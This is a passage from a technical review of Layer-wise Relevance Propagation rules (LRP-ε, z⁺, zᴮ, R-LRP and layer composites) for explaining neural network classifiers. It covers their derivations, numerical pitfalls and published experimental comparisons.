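An early test of heavy filtering favoured the signed rule. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) explained the decisions of a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image classifier that summarises many small patches in one long vector. They replaced parts of each image with random content, starting with the most relevant, and measured how far the class score fell. LRP-ε with ε = 100 gave the best heatmaps, although it broke conservation. It outperformed a rule that avoids cancellation by splitting relevance according to the absolute size of each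 contribution. However, this classifier has only one step that uses a stabiliser, so the test doesn't show how losses build up over many layers.

ISNet uses the filter while training a deep network. For each training image, LRP produces one heatmap per class, and training penalises any relevance outside the object. Bassi and colleagues set ε to 0.01 in every layer except the first, where they use a rule designed for pixel values. They argue that ε removes noise because it mostly affects neurons with small activations, and that LRP-0 maps would be too noisy for this kind of training.

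To test the argument, they trained a second version of ISNet with gradient × input maps, which are equivalent to LRP-0 in a ReLU network. In the training images, a geometric shape in the background indicated the class. In one set of test images, the shape indicated the wrong class, so a network that relied on it would fail. The table gives the F1 scores on these images, averaged over classes. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

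| Task and network | Ordinary training | ISNet with gradient × input | ISNet with LRP-ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds, VGG-19 (19 layers) | 0.071 | 0.545 | 0.548 |
| COVID-19 X-rays, DenseNet121 (121 layers) | 0.195 | 0.417 | 0.775 |
| Facial attributes, DenseNet121 | 0.398 | 0.503 | 0.807 |

The two versions perform equally well on the shallower network, and LRP-ε performs much better on the deeper one. This fits the claim that a filter matters more as gradients get noisier with depth. But the two networks are also tested on different tasks, and the LRP-ε version uses a different rule in its first layer, so ε may not account for the whole difference.

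Without the filter, noisy maps seem to have disrupted training on the facial-attribute task. The gradient × input version scored about 0.50 whether the shapes were helpful, misleading or absent, so it had learned to ignore them but had not learned the task well. These results are good evidence that ε makes LRP maps easier to train on, and weaker evidence that it makes a single map more faithful to a finished network.

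Bassi and colleagues also tried the γ and αβ rules in preliminary experiments, and neither made the classifier resistant to background bias. They say γ failed because it neglects negative evidence, although the rule only gives such evidence less weight. These trials support the signed rule, but the paper mentions them only in passing and gives no scores.

Signed maps have a drawback, which Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024) describe in their later paper, *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*. To save time, they explain all the class scores in a single pass, but positive relevance from one class can then cancel negative relevance from another and hide the influence of the background. One of their new designs therefore penalises both an LRP-ε map and a z⁺ map. The z⁺ map avoids cancellation because it has no negative relevance, while the LRP-ε map includes the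 negative evidence that z⁺ misses.

A larger ε can have little effect in a shallow network. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, studied a ReLU network with three hidden layers that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-equation example of chaos. They set ε to 0.1, which they call "relatively large", to smooth the flow of relevance. Across 500 states, the LRP-ε scores correlated at 0.95 with gradient × input. Since gradient × input is the same as LRP-0 in this network, the correlation measures the effect of ε, which was modest. For a version with LRP-α1β0 in the next-to-last layer, the correlation was only 0.68.

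Higgs and colleagues also computed reference explanations directly from the Lorenz equations. LRP-ε agreed closely with a reference that multiplies each variable by the true derivative of the forecast, and LRP-α1β0 agreed less well. This comparison favours LRP-ε because the reference has the same form as gradient × input. They also make a physical argument for signed rules that does not depend on this comparison. Weather and climate reflect a balance between opposing processes, such as forcing and dissipation, and a rule that favours positive contributions distorts that balance. They add that positive rules may still suit a search for the causes of an extreme event such as a heatwave.

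### Matching ε to the scale of a layer

The values of ε in these papers range from 10⁻¹⁶ to 100. They are hard to compare because the effect of ε depends on the size of the pre-activations. An ε of 0.1 is negligible in a layer where a typical pre-activation is 50, but it removes most of the relevance where a typical one is 0.02.

The scale of a layer is also partly arbitrary. In a ReLU network, a user can multiply one layer's weights and biases by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10 without changing any output. This makes the first layer's pre-activations ten times larger. With ε = 0.1, a neuron whose pre-activation rises from 0.1 to 1 passes down 91% of its relevance instead of 50%, so the heatmap changes even though the network computes the same function.

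A relative stabiliser avoids this problem by taking its size from the layer. The user chooses a fraction c and sets

ε = c · √(mean of zⱼ² over the neurons in the layer)

The square root is the layer's root-mean-square (RMS) pre-activation. If all the pre-activations grow tenfold, so does ε, and each neuron passes down the same share of its relevance. The user can therefore use the same filtering strength for layers of any scale. With c = 0.25, a neuron whose pre-activation equals the RMS value passes down 80% of its relevance, one at a tenth of that value passes down 29%, and one at four times that value passes down 94%.

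Relevance losses still build up across layers with a relative ε. If each layer loses a fifth of its relevance, about 0.001% of the output reaches the input after 50 layers. An ε this large is practical only in a few layers, which is one reason to combine LRP-ε with other rules. The RMS is also sensitive to outliers. If 99 neurons have a pre-activation of 1 and one has a pre-activation of 100, the RMS is about 10. With c = 0.25, the 99 ordinary neurons then pass down only 28% of their relevance.

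### Adding ε with the right sign

*Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification* (2022) adds the stabiliser ε to pre-activations that are zero or positive and subtracts it from negative ones. Code that always adds ε, like one rule in the Zennit user's script, pushes negative pre-activations towards zero or past it. The table shows the factor by which each version multiplies the LRP-0 portions when ε = 0.1.

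| Pre-activation | ε with the sign of z | ε always added |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 0.6 | 3 |
| −0.10 | 0.5 | undefined |
| −0.05 | 0.33 | −1 |

If ε is added without the sign of the pre-activation, it can triple the portions of relevance, cause a division by zero or reverse the sign of every portion. This error matters only where a neuron with a negative pre-activation can hold relevance: at an output that can be negative, in the last layer of a residual block, and in networks whose activation functions let some negative values through.

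Higgs and colleagues' formula for LRP-ε omits the sign, as does the one in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. If the code for the Lorenz network follows the printed formula, the error could affect only the output layer, because all the hidden neurons are ReLUs.

The sign function in common numerical libraries returns 0 at zero instead of +1, so code that copies the formula directly can still divide by zero.

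### Computing the signed rule without ε

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* computes LRP-0 as gradient × input, and so without a stabiliser. It does this with the automatic differentiation built into deep-learning software, and the linear layers need no change.

The nonlinear layers need a small change. For an activation function g, the modified network computes

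z · [g(z) / z]

and treats the bracket as a constant during the backward pass. The output is still g(z), so the network makes the same predictions. The gradient, however, is now the ratio of output to input that Ancona and colleagues described. Multiplying this gradient by z gives back exactly the relevance that the neuron held, as LRP requires. The paper treats normalisation layers in a similar way, by holding the standard deviation constant.

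The division that remains in the bracket is harmless for the activation functions in most language models. For GELU and SiLU, two smooth alternatives to ReLU, the ratio always lies between 0 and 1. When z is exactly zero, the output is also zero, so there is no relevance to pass down.

This method is also faster than computing the relevance explicitly in each layer. It ran 1.8 to 2 times as fast as LXT, an existing LRP toolbox, on BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters, and about 1.6 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B. Numerical precision had almost no effect on the benchmark scores in the paper, so rounding error was probably not a serious problem in these models.

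Computing the rule without ε does not solve the cancellation problem. The neuron with contributions of +5 and −4.9 still passes down +50 and −49, and the map for a deep ReLU classifier is still noisy. Omitting ε also removes the filter that ISNet depends on.

Supporters of signed LRP therefore disagree about ε. Bassi and colleagues value it because it absorbs relevance, whereas *A Close Look* warns that it may dampen the explanation or add noise. They may differ partly because Bassi and colleagues study image classifiers, while *A Close Look* deals with language models and acknowledges that other rules suit convolutional layers better. *A Close Look* also shows how to compute LRP-α1β0 by automatic differentiation without a stabiliser, so avoiding ε is not a reason to prefer the signed rule over a positive one.

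### Replacing the denominator with a count

*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (R-LRP) keeps signed contributions but replaces the pre-activation in the denominator with Mⱼ, the number of inputs to the neuron:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / Mⱼ) · Rⱼ

Since Mⱼ is at least 1, the denominator is never close to zero, and the user has no parameter to set. For convolutional layers, a second factor adjusts for the number of neurons each input feeds.

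R-LRP has no stabiliser, but it behaves much like LRP-ε with a very large ε. When ε is far larger than every pre-activation in a fully connected ReLU layer, the denominator zⱼ + ε is almost the same for all neurons. Each input's score is then roughly proportional to the sum of its contributions, each multiplied by the relevance of the neuron it feeds. R-LRP scores are proportional to the same sum. In the earlier example with inputs A, B and C, R-LRP assigns 1.7, 25.0 and 6.7 if each neuron has three inputs, and LRP-ε at ε = 10 ranks the inputs in the same order.

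The paper states that R-LRP satisfies conservation up to a constant factor, but the factor varies from neuron to neuron. Without a bias, each neuron passes down its relevance multiplied by its pre-activation and divided by Mⱼ. The two neurons in the example have relevance of 1 and 10 and pass down 0.03 and 33.3, so a ratio of 1 to 10 becomes 1 to 1,000. This increases the relative contribution of strongly active neurons at every layer, so pixel scores no longer represent shares of the output.

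R-LRP nevertheless did well in the paper's own tests. Each test kept only the most relevant part of an image, blacked out the rest, and checked whether the network still gave the right class. On a simple network for handwritten digits, all the methods quickly passed 95% accuracy. A harder test used 5,000 photographs of cats and dogs and a classifier built on VGG-16. With 15% of the input values kept, accuracy was 81% for R-LRP and 62% for the next-best rule. On 2,000 ImageNet-style images, R-LRP also came first for VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50. LRP-ε did worst on the two VGG networks, with about 2.5% accuracy when a quarter of the pixels were kept.

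These results count against LRP-ε with a small stabiliser, at least as a rule for every layer of an image classifier. They are less informative about a well-chosen ε. The experiments on the digit network used only ε = 0.01 and 0.001, and no relative values. None of the competing methods combined different rules in different layers. The test may also favour compact maps, since a mostly black image is unlike the training images, and a connected piece of an object may be easier to recognise than scattered pixels.

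On ResNet-50, LRP-ε caused numerical overflow unless ε was greater than 1, and the resulting maps were poor. The missing sign in the paper's formula could have caused this, since ResNet-50 is built from residual blocks. If the code also omits the sign, the failure on ResNet-50 is evidence against the implementation, not LRP-ε.

R-LRP also needs a division in residual networks. Simply adding the scores from the block and the shortcut produced visible artefacts because the two sets had different scales. R-LRP therefore divides by the sum of each branch's scores to rescale them, so that the branch's total relevance is the same at its start and its end. The scores include both positive and negative values, so if they nearly cancel, the method again divides by a number close to zero.

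## The case for Deep Taylor Decomposition's positive rules

The z⁺ rule prevents positive and negative contributions from cancelling by sharing relevance among the positive ones only. It therefore needs no stabiliser to limit the damage from cancellation, and it has no setting to tune. It also has a derivation, which shows what the rule assumes about a network and where those assumptions fail.

Montavon and colleagues begin by requiring that a heatmap conserve relevance and be positive, meaning that no score is below zero. They call a map with both properties consistent. When the output is zero because the object is absent, a consistent map must be zero everywhere, whereas a signed map can contain large positive and negative scores that cancel.

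Positivity is a strong assumption because it treats the network as having no evidence against the class. Positivity and conservation also don't determine how relevance is divided among the pixels, since giving every pixel an equal share satisfies both. That division has to come from the Taylor expansion.

### Deriving the rules for one layer

The derivation starts with a small network. A detection layer of ReLU neurons reads the inputs, and a pooling neuron adds up their activations to give the output f:

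xⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ)

f = Σⱼ xⱼ

Every bias bⱼ must be zero or negative. An input of all zeros then gives an output of zero, so the network has at least one root point.

The first step divides f among the detection neurons. At a root point their activations add up to zero, and since ReLU activations cannot be negative, each one is zero. The derivative of f with respect to each activation is 1, so the Taylor term for neuron j is its activation, and Rⱼ = xⱼ.

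The second step divides Rⱼ among the inputs. Seen as a function of the inputs, Rⱼ is a ReLU with many possible roots. To pick one, choose a direction v and move the input along it, from xᵢ to xᵢ − t·vᵢ, until the neuron reaches zero. This happens at t = Rⱼ / Σₖ vₖwₖⱼ. The Taylor term for input i is the weight wᵢⱼ times the distance that input has moved, which gives a general formula:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = vᵢwᵢⱼ / (Σₖ vₖwₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

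The neuron's response is linear between the root and the actual input, so a first-order expansion is exact and the portions add up to Rⱼ for any direction v. Each propagation rule corresponds to a choice of v, and the sensible choice depends on which inputs can occur.

If the inputs can be any real numbers, the shortest way to a root runs along the weights themselves, vᵢ = wᵢⱼ. This gives the w² rule:

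Rᵢ←ⱼ = wᵢⱼ² / (Σₖ wₖⱼ²) · Rⱼ

However, the nearest root may be an impossible input, such as one with a negative ReLU activation. For non-negative inputs, Montavon and colleagues move only the inputs with positive weights, lowering each in proportion to its value. If all of these inputs reached zero, only negative contributions and a non-positive bias would remain, so the neuron's output would be zero. The path therefore always contains a root, and it never leaves the non-negative range. With vᵢ = xᵢ for positive weights and 0 for the others, the general formula becomes the z⁺ rule.

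Pixels have a lowest possible value lᵢ and a highest possible value hᵢ, with zero between them or at one end. Here the path leads towards the worst possible image for the neuron, in which every pixel with a positive weight has its lowest value and every pixel with a negative weight its highest. The result is the zᴮ rule, where B stands for the box of allowed values:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = qᵢⱼ / (Σₖ qₖⱼ) · Rⱼ, with qᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − lᵢ)wᵢⱼ⁺ + (xᵢ − hᵢ)wᵢⱼ⁻

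Neither term of qᵢⱼ can be negative. The bounds add constants to the denominator, much as a stabiliser does, but they are there to keep the shares positive rather than to prevent division by zero.

The earlier example neuron, with contributions of +3 and −1, shows how the rules differ. Suppose both its inputs equal 1, its weights are 3 and −1, it has no bias, and its relevance is 2.

| Rule | Root point | First input receives | Second input receives |
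|---|---|---|---|
| w² | (0.4, 1.2) | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| z⁺ | (0.33, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| zᴮ, inputs between −1 and 2 | (0.43, 1.29) | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 3 | −1 |

Under w² and zᴮ, the second input gets positive relevance although it lowered the activation. These rules compare the input with a root at which the second value is higher, and relative to that root, a value of only 1 raises the activation. Similarly, zᴮ can assign relevance to a black pixel where the neuron has a negative weight, because a bright pixel there would have lowered the activation.

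Montavon and colleagues prove that the w² rule gives consistent maps for this network on any input, the z⁺ rule on non-negative inputs, and the zᴮ rule on inputs within the box.

### The signed rules as Taylor expansions

LRP-0 fits the same formula. Its direction is the input itself, vᵢ = xᵢ, so all the inputs shrink together towards zero, including those with negative weights, which receive negative shares. In this derivation the denominator contains only the contributions and no bias, so LRP-0 conserves relevance exactly, whereas a negative bias in the denominator would have inflated it.

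LRP-ε comes from stopping on this path before the root. Take an active neuron without a bias and make the expansion at x̃ = s·x, where s is a fraction between 0 and 1. At that point the neuron still has a relevance of s·Rⱼ, and the Taylor terms divide only the remainder. Choosing

s = ε / (zⱼ + ε)

turns the portions into zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) · Rⱼ, which is LRP-ε. With ε = 0.5, the expansion point for the example neuron is a fifth of the actual input. The neuron's relevance there is 0.4, exactly the amount that the stabiliser absorbed earlier. What leaks away under LRP-ε is thus the value of the function at a point that is not a root.

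A Taylor expansion can therefore produce signed rules as well as positive ones, so the preference for z⁺ needs further support. One argument for z⁺ is its positivity, which a user may or may not want. Another is that a good root should remove the evidence for the object while changing as little else as possible. By this standard z⁺ does better than LRP-0, because its root is always at least as near to the actual input. In the example, the z⁺ root is 0.67 from the input and the LRP-0 root is 1.41 from it. Researchers disagree about whether either root is a legitimate point for the expansion.

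### Extending the derivation to deep networks

In a deeper network, a hidden neuron's relevance depends on the layers above as well as on its own inputs. A Taylor expansion requires an explicit function for this dependence. Montavon and colleagues call such a function a relevance model and propose two, both built to resemble the one-layer network so that the same rules apply.

The min-max model learns the function from data. For a neuron with relevance R, it fits a small network with weights uᵢⱼ:

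R ≈ Σⱼ max(0, Σᵢ xᵢuᵢⱼ + aⱼ), with aⱼ = min(0, Σₗ Rₗuₗⱼ + dⱼ)

The Rₗ are relevances from the layer above, and dⱼ is a learned constant. aⱼ acts as a negative bias that keeps a unit inactive unless the higher layers assign relevance to something that matches the unit's feature. Training minimises the squared difference between predicted and true relevance, and any remaining error becomes an error in conservation. The model also assumes that aⱼ hardly changes when the inputs do. Training such a model for every neuron would be impractical in a large network.

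The training-free model replaces learning with algebra. If the z⁺ rule has already explained the layer above, the relevance of a pooling neuron can be written as

R = (Σⱼ xⱼ) · c · d

The sum runs over the detection neurons that feed the pool. The factor c is the pooled value divided by that sum, and d contains everything from the layers above. If we treat c and d as constants, the expression is the one-layer network multiplied by a fixed number. The z⁺ rule then applies to this layer, and the same reasoning applies to each layer below it, down to the pixels.

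Neither factor is exactly constant. For sum pooling c is always 1, but for max pooling it is 1 when one neuron is active and 1/2 when two are equally active. The denominators in d contain the activations of other neurons. Montavon and colleagues describe the dependence as weak but do not measure it.

The "Deep Taylor" setting in software uses z⁺ in every hidden layer because the derivation requires each neuron's relevance to be its activation times a positive factor. The w² and zᴮ rules can violate this requirement by giving relevance to a neuron whose activation is zero, so they are available only in the first layer, where propagation ends.

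### Why the z⁺ rule withstands depth

Call the sum of a neuron's positive contributions p and the size of its negative ones |n|. An active ReLU neuron has the activation

xⱼ = p − |n| + bⱼ

If the bias is not positive, p, the denominator of the z⁺ rule, is at least as large as the activation. It is therefore greater than zero at every neuron that holds relevance. Division of zero by zero can occur only at inactive neurons, which have no relevance to pass down, and code can guard against that case without changing the map.

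The z⁺ rule loses no relevance because its formula has neither a stabiliser nor a bias. Every portion of relevance it assigns is positive, so nothing cancels. For the neuron with contributions of +3 and −2.9, LRP-0 multiplied absolute relevance by 59, while z⁺ multiplies it by exactly 1. After fifty layers, both the scores and their absolute values still add up to the output.

The rule should also reduce the noise that LRP-0 inherits from the gradient. Suppose a neuron's relevance is ten times its activation. Its first input contributes +5, and the contribution of the second changes slightly from one image to the next:

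| Second contribution | Activation | LRP-0 portions | z⁺ portions |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.9 | 0.1 | 50 and −49 | 1 and 0 |
| −4.99 | 0.01 | 50 and −49.9 | 0.1 and 0 |
| −5.1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Under LRP-0, a barely active neuron passes down large portions of relevance that disappear abruptly when it switches off, whereas under z⁺ the portions shrink gradually as the activation approaches zero. A small change to an image can switch many neurons in a deep network on or off, so avoiding these jumps should make the heatmap steadier.

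None of this guarantees a useful map. For example, Otsuki and colleagues got over-concentrated z⁺ scores on ResNet-50. Steadiness may also reduce class sensitivity.

### Positive biases and negative inputs

The guarantees depend on conditions in the derivation that ordinary networks break. Training usually leaves some biases positive, and merging batch normalisation into a neighbouring layer can create more. Suppose a neuron's only input contributes −1 and its bias is +3. The neuron is active and may hold a relevance of 2, but the z⁺ denominator is zero, so the rule cannot pass that relevance to the input. If the input contributes +1 instead, the activation is 4, and z⁺ attributes all of it to the input, although the bias supplied three quarters.

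For networks trained without the constraint, Montavon and colleagues treat a positive bias as an extra neuron and add it to the denominator. In the first case, the bias then receives the whole relevance of 2. In the second, where the relevance is 4, the input receives 1 and the bias receives 3. This division is more accurate, but relevance assigned to a bias never reaches the pixels, so losses can build up over many layers as they do with LRP-ε. In their experiments, Binder and colleagues instead set the biases to zero during the backward pass, which avoids the losses but attributes the biases' effects to the inputs.

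When some inputs are negative, contributions can cancel again under the z⁺ rule. Suppose two inputs are 2 and −2, with weights of 1 and 0.9. Both weights are positive, so the rule includes both contributions, +2 and −1.8. These sum to a denominator of 0.2, which gives shares of 10 and −9.

LRP-α1β0 avoids this problem because it uses the sign of each contribution, so the first input receives all the relevance. In ReLU networks the problem arises mainly at the input pixels, which preprocessing often shifts below zero, and the zᴮ rule is designed to handle them. Networks with GELU or SiLU activations also have negative values in their hidden layers.

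Even LRP-α1β0 fails if a neuron holds relevance but has no positive contributions, as can happen in the last layer of a residual block. DTD also assumes that the function being explained is never negative, but a classifier's score before the softmax is often negative. Starting from a negative score would make every pixel's relevance negative or zero.

### Tests on digits and photographs

Montavon and colleagues tested the one-layer derivation on images of 28 by 56 pixels, each showing two handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset side by side. A network with 400 detection neurons learned to output 100 if one of the digits was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The other digit, a distractor, was always between 4 and 9. They kept every bias at or below zero during training.

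"Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition" compares the w² and zᴮ rules with two older methods. Sensitivity analysis scores each pixel by the squared derivative of the output. Standard Taylor decomposition expands the whole network once, at the nearest point where the output is below a tenth of its original value.

| Method | Appearance of the heatmap | Do the scores add up to the output? |
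|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | Uneven, with much relevance at the empty border | No |
| Standard Taylor decomposition | Selective but incomplete | No, much relevance is lost |
| DTD with w² | Blurred and slightly out of line with the digit | Yes |
| DTD with zᴮ | Blurred but complete and well aligned | Yes |

In plots of individual images, the total DTD relevance matched the output and no scores were negative. The proofs predict both results, so the plots confirm that the code is correct but not that the explanations are. Checking whether relevance lands on the right digit is a better test, but it mostly did for all four methods, so this test does not distinguish between them.

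A second network for the same task had two detection layers of 400 neurons, with the first layer's outputs summed in groups of four. Standard Taylor decomposition and sensitivity analysis now gave noisy, incomplete maps. With either relevance model, DTD's maps looked much like those for the shallower network. The training-free model conserved relevance fully, and the min-max model almost fully.

In the supplement, Montavon and colleagues also applied the older LRP rules to both networks. Depending on the settings, some relevance stayed on the wrong digit or negative relevance appeared in black areas. The comparison is not quite even, because DTD used a special rule for the pixels while LRP used one rule throughout. Black pixels had a value of −0.5, so they made contributions that the ordinary LRP rules had to account for. Some of these artefacts may therefore come from the pixel coding rather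 than the hidden layers.

The experiments on photographs used the training-free method on CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, without retraining either network. The zᴮ rule handled the first convolutional layer, and the z⁺ rule handled all the others. Relevance passed unchanged through the normalisation layers. The main gallery contains eight images, including a shark, a pair of frogs and a motorcycle.

The two networks' heatmaps were very similar and covered whole objects, while sensitivity analysis put most of the relevance on a few pixels. GoogLeNet, the more accurate classifier, also had the better heatmaps. In both networks, some relevance went to the background when the object was hard to pick out, as with overlapping sheep or a scooter on a busy street.

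The best settings for LRP varied across models and datasets. LRP-α2β1 suited CaffeNet, but its maps were too sparse on GoogLeNet and contained much negative relevance on the digits. Montavon and colleagues conclude that DTD depends less on the choice of model and dataset than LRP does, which matters to users who have no reference explanation to tune against.

They also concede that LRP's heatmaps were sharper, placed very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image, and showed less of a grid pattern, which arises because the first convolutional filter moves several pixels at a time (four in CaffeNet, two in GoogLeNet). They call this a "superiority of LRP on these particular aspects" and leave explaining it to future work.

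The paper gives no numerical score for the CaffeNet and GoogLeNet maps, so all of these judgements about photographs come from looking at the maps. It plots conservation only for the digit networks and so doesn't show how much relevance the positive biases absorbed in the larger networks. The similarity between the two classifiers' maps may mean that the method is reliable, or that it tends to highlight the same prominent shapes in any network.

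### Bounds on the scores and measurements in deep networks

The limit on relevance given earlier is constant at any depth for LRP-α1β0 and grows exponentially with depth for LRP-α2β1. Binder and colleagues proved both limits by tracking positive and negative relevance separately through each layer. Under LRP-α1β0, each neuron divides its relevance into non-negative fractions that add up to 1, so repeating this step cannot increase the total amount of relevance.

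Under LRP-α2β1, a neuron holding one unit of relevance passes down two units with the same sign and one with the opposite sign. The absolute total can therefore triple at each layer, which gives an upper bound of 3ⁿ after n layers. At ten layers this bound is 59,049, which is tighter than the published 786,432, but it still grows exponentially with depth.

For the γ rule, the limit requires γ to be greater than 1 and each neuron's negative contributions to be smaller than √γ times its positive ones. Active ReLU neurons without a positive bias always meet the second condition, but neurons at the end of a residual block may not. With γ = 100 and ten layers, the limit on the range of scores is about 1,600, compared with 1 for LRP-α1β0.

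Binder and colleagues use these limits to calculate how many altered copies of an image a user must average for a reliable heatmap. The number grows with the square of the range between the limits. With LRP-α1β0, 185 copies are enough to bring a given pixel's average within 0.1 of its long-run value with 95% probability, regardless of the network's depth. This guarantee is weak in practice because a typical pixel in a photograph holds far less than a tenth of the total relevance.

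Keeping negative relevance does make maps less steady, but the measured differences were much smaller than worst cases such as 3⁵⁰ on a 50-layer network. In a revised version of the study, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026, Binder and colleagues repeat the experiment described earlier, comparing the average maps of two sets of altered copies. With 25 copies per set, the distance between the unscaled averages was 2 to 11 times as large for LRP-α2β1 as for LRP-α1β0, depending on the network and the alteration.

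The next table gives the revised results, with every average map rescaled to the same length. Each figure is the median distance for gradient × input divided by the median distance for the LRP rule, so a figure above 1 means the LRP maps were more consistent. Swin-V2-Tiny is an image transformer.

| Network | LRP-α1β0, noise | LRP-α1β0, colour | LRP-α2β1, noise | LRP-α2β1, colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
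| ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 6.5 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | 6.5 | 6.4 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

LRP's advantage is clearer in these numbers than in the 2025 version. On EfficientNet-V2-S under colour changes, gradient × input was slightly ahead before, but LRP-α2β1 is now about four times as consistent. LRP-α1β0 does better than LRP-α2β1 in every row.

Favouring positive contributions is not enough to get this benefit. At γ = 1,000, the γ rule should behave almost like LRP-α1β0, but Binder and colleagues found it less consistent than gradient × input on EfficientNet-V2-S, with ratios of 0.8 for noise and 0.3 for colour changes. A likely cause is that the γ rule still uses a single denominator for both signs. EfficientNet uses SiLU activations and residual connections, so neurons with mostly negative contributions can have relevance, and a large γ can bring their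 denominators close to zero.

Binder and colleagues also tested faithfulness to the network, which is a different property from consistency. They removed parts of 1,000 ImageNet images, starting with the most relevant, and recorded how quickly the class score fell. In agreement with the consistency results, faithfulness deteriorated on all three networks when β was too high or γ too low. They do not claim that any one rule is best overall, since the choice involves trade-offs between measures of quality.

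### Whether depth itself has been tested

There is less evidence on LRP-ε than the theory suggests. In the abstract of the 2025 paper, Binder and colleagues contrast the weight-independent limits of the αβ rule with those of LRP-ε, but the paper neither derives a limit for LRP-ε nor includes the rule in its experiments. Gradient × input is a fair substitute for LRP-ε only in a ReLU network with a negligible ε, so results for it don't apply to a stabiliser large enough to filter noise, such as the one in ISNet.

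Montavon and colleagues make the most direct claim about depth. They say that standard Taylor decomposition and sensitivity analysis work poorly on a deeper network, while DTD does not. However, they varied the depth only from one detection layer to two. CaffeNet and GoogLeNet differ more in depth, with 8 and 22 layers, but they also differ in filter sizes, layout and accuracy. The 2017 tutorial's remark that LRP-α1β0 was more stable on GoogLeNet is a comparison with LRP-α2β1, not with LRP-ε.

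None of these studies compares z⁺ with a well-chosen LRP-ε while changing only the number of layers. One could do this by training plain networks of, say, 5, 10, 20 and 40 layers on the same images, applying either z⁺ or LRP with a relative ε in the hidden layers and the same rule at the pixels, and measuring conservation, consistency and faithfulness at each depth. The claim that the positive rules degrade less than LRP-ε as depth increases rests on the arithmetic of a single layer, which is sound when its conditions hold, and on comparisons with other methods.

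## The case for using different rules at different depths

Supporters of composites argue for using different rules at different depths, rather than LRP-ε or the z⁺ rule for nearly the whole network. They argue that a signed rule such as LRP-ε suits a classifier's top layers, which are few and close to the class score, because it can record evidence against the class before much noise builds up. In their view, a rule that favours positive contributions, such as z⁺, is better for the many layers below, where noise accumulates.

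### The standard composite

The usual reference for composites is the 2019 chapter *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Montavon (2016), in *Tutorial*, a programming guide that he updated to accompany the chapter, applies its scheme to VGG-16:

| Part of VGG-16 | Rule | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers at the top | LRP-0 | None |
| Upper six convolutional layers | LRP-ε | ε = 0.25 × the layer's RMS pre-activation |
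| Next six convolutional layers | γ rule | γ = 0.25 |
| First convolutional layer | zᴮ rule | Lowest and highest pixel values |

Samek and colleagues reserve LRP-0 for the very top of the network because it follows the function and its gradient closely, which is an advantage only while the function is simple. In the layers below, they use LRP-ε to filter out noise. Its Taylor expansion point is also closer to the actual input than that of LRP-0, so fewer irrelevant factors enter the explanation.

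In a long stack of convolutional layers, it becomes hard to tell whether a single pixel contributed positively or negatively. Samek and colleagues consider it more practical to assign relevance to groups of pixels, and favouring positive contributions does this. The zᴮ rule propagates relevance to the pixels, as in DTD.

In Montavon's example, VGG-16 gives a street scene a score of 11.0 for "castle" and 7.1 for "street sign". The heatmap for "castle" shows positive relevance on the building's outline and negative relevance on a traffic sign and a nearby roof. The composite can show this evidence against the class because γ is finite and the upper layers use signed rules.

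The composite does not conserve relevance, because a typical neuron loses a fifth of the relevance it receives at this setting of ε. The code uses this setting in eight layers, including two pooling layers. If each layer kept 80% of its relevance, about 17% of the output relevance would remain after these eight.

The choice of rules also depends on the architecture. Montavon's code adds ε without giving it the sign of the pre-activation. This is harmless in VGG-16 but unsafe in residual networks, where the γ rule can also fail.

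### Whether composites locate the object better

Researchers adopted composites because the heatmaps looked better. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) was the first paper to measure the benefit. Its composite is simpler than the one in the table above, with LRP-ε and a very small ε in the fully connected layers and an αβ rule in the convolutional layers. In the first layer, some versions also use the flat rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs.

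They measured how much of the positive relevance falls inside a box that human annotators had drawn around the object:

μ = (positive relevance inside the box) / (positive relevance in the whole image)

A high μ is easier to reach when the object is large, so a second measure, μ_w, multiplies μ by the area of the image divided by the area of the box. If a box covers a quarter of the image and holds half the positive relevance, μ is 0.5 and μ_w is 2. A map with equal scores everywhere gets a μ_w of 1.

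These measures make sense only if the network bases its decision on the object. To check this, Kohlbrenner and colleagues covered either the object or the rest of the image with the average colour. Covering the object lowered the class score more, especially for small objects.

They tested CaffeNet on about 10,000 photographs from Pascal VOC 2007, many of which show several kinds of object. They tested VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which have one labelled class each. For comparison, they included Guided Backprop, a gradient method that discards negative signals during the backward pass.

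| Rules | CaffeNet, μ_w | CaffeNet, μ | VGG-16, μ_w | VGG-16, μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite with LRP-α2β1 and the flat rule | 2.72 | 0.532 | 1.90 | 0.714 |
| Composite with LRP-α1β0 | 2.66 | 0.539 | 1.70 | 0.690 |
| LRP-0 in every layer | 2.13 | 0.480 | 1.35 | 0.632 |
| LRP-α2β1 in every layer | 1.84 | 0.452 | 1.70 or 1.80 | 0.706 or 0.693 |
| LRP-α1β0 in every layer | 1.49 | 0.403 | 1.61 | 0.699 |
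| Guided Backprop | 1.94 | 0.470 | 1.64 | 0.710 |
| Equal score for every pixel | 1.00 | 0.322 | 1.00 | 0.547 |

(The published VGG-16 results list LRP-α2β1 in every layer twice, with different values. One of the two rows probably belongs to a composite.)

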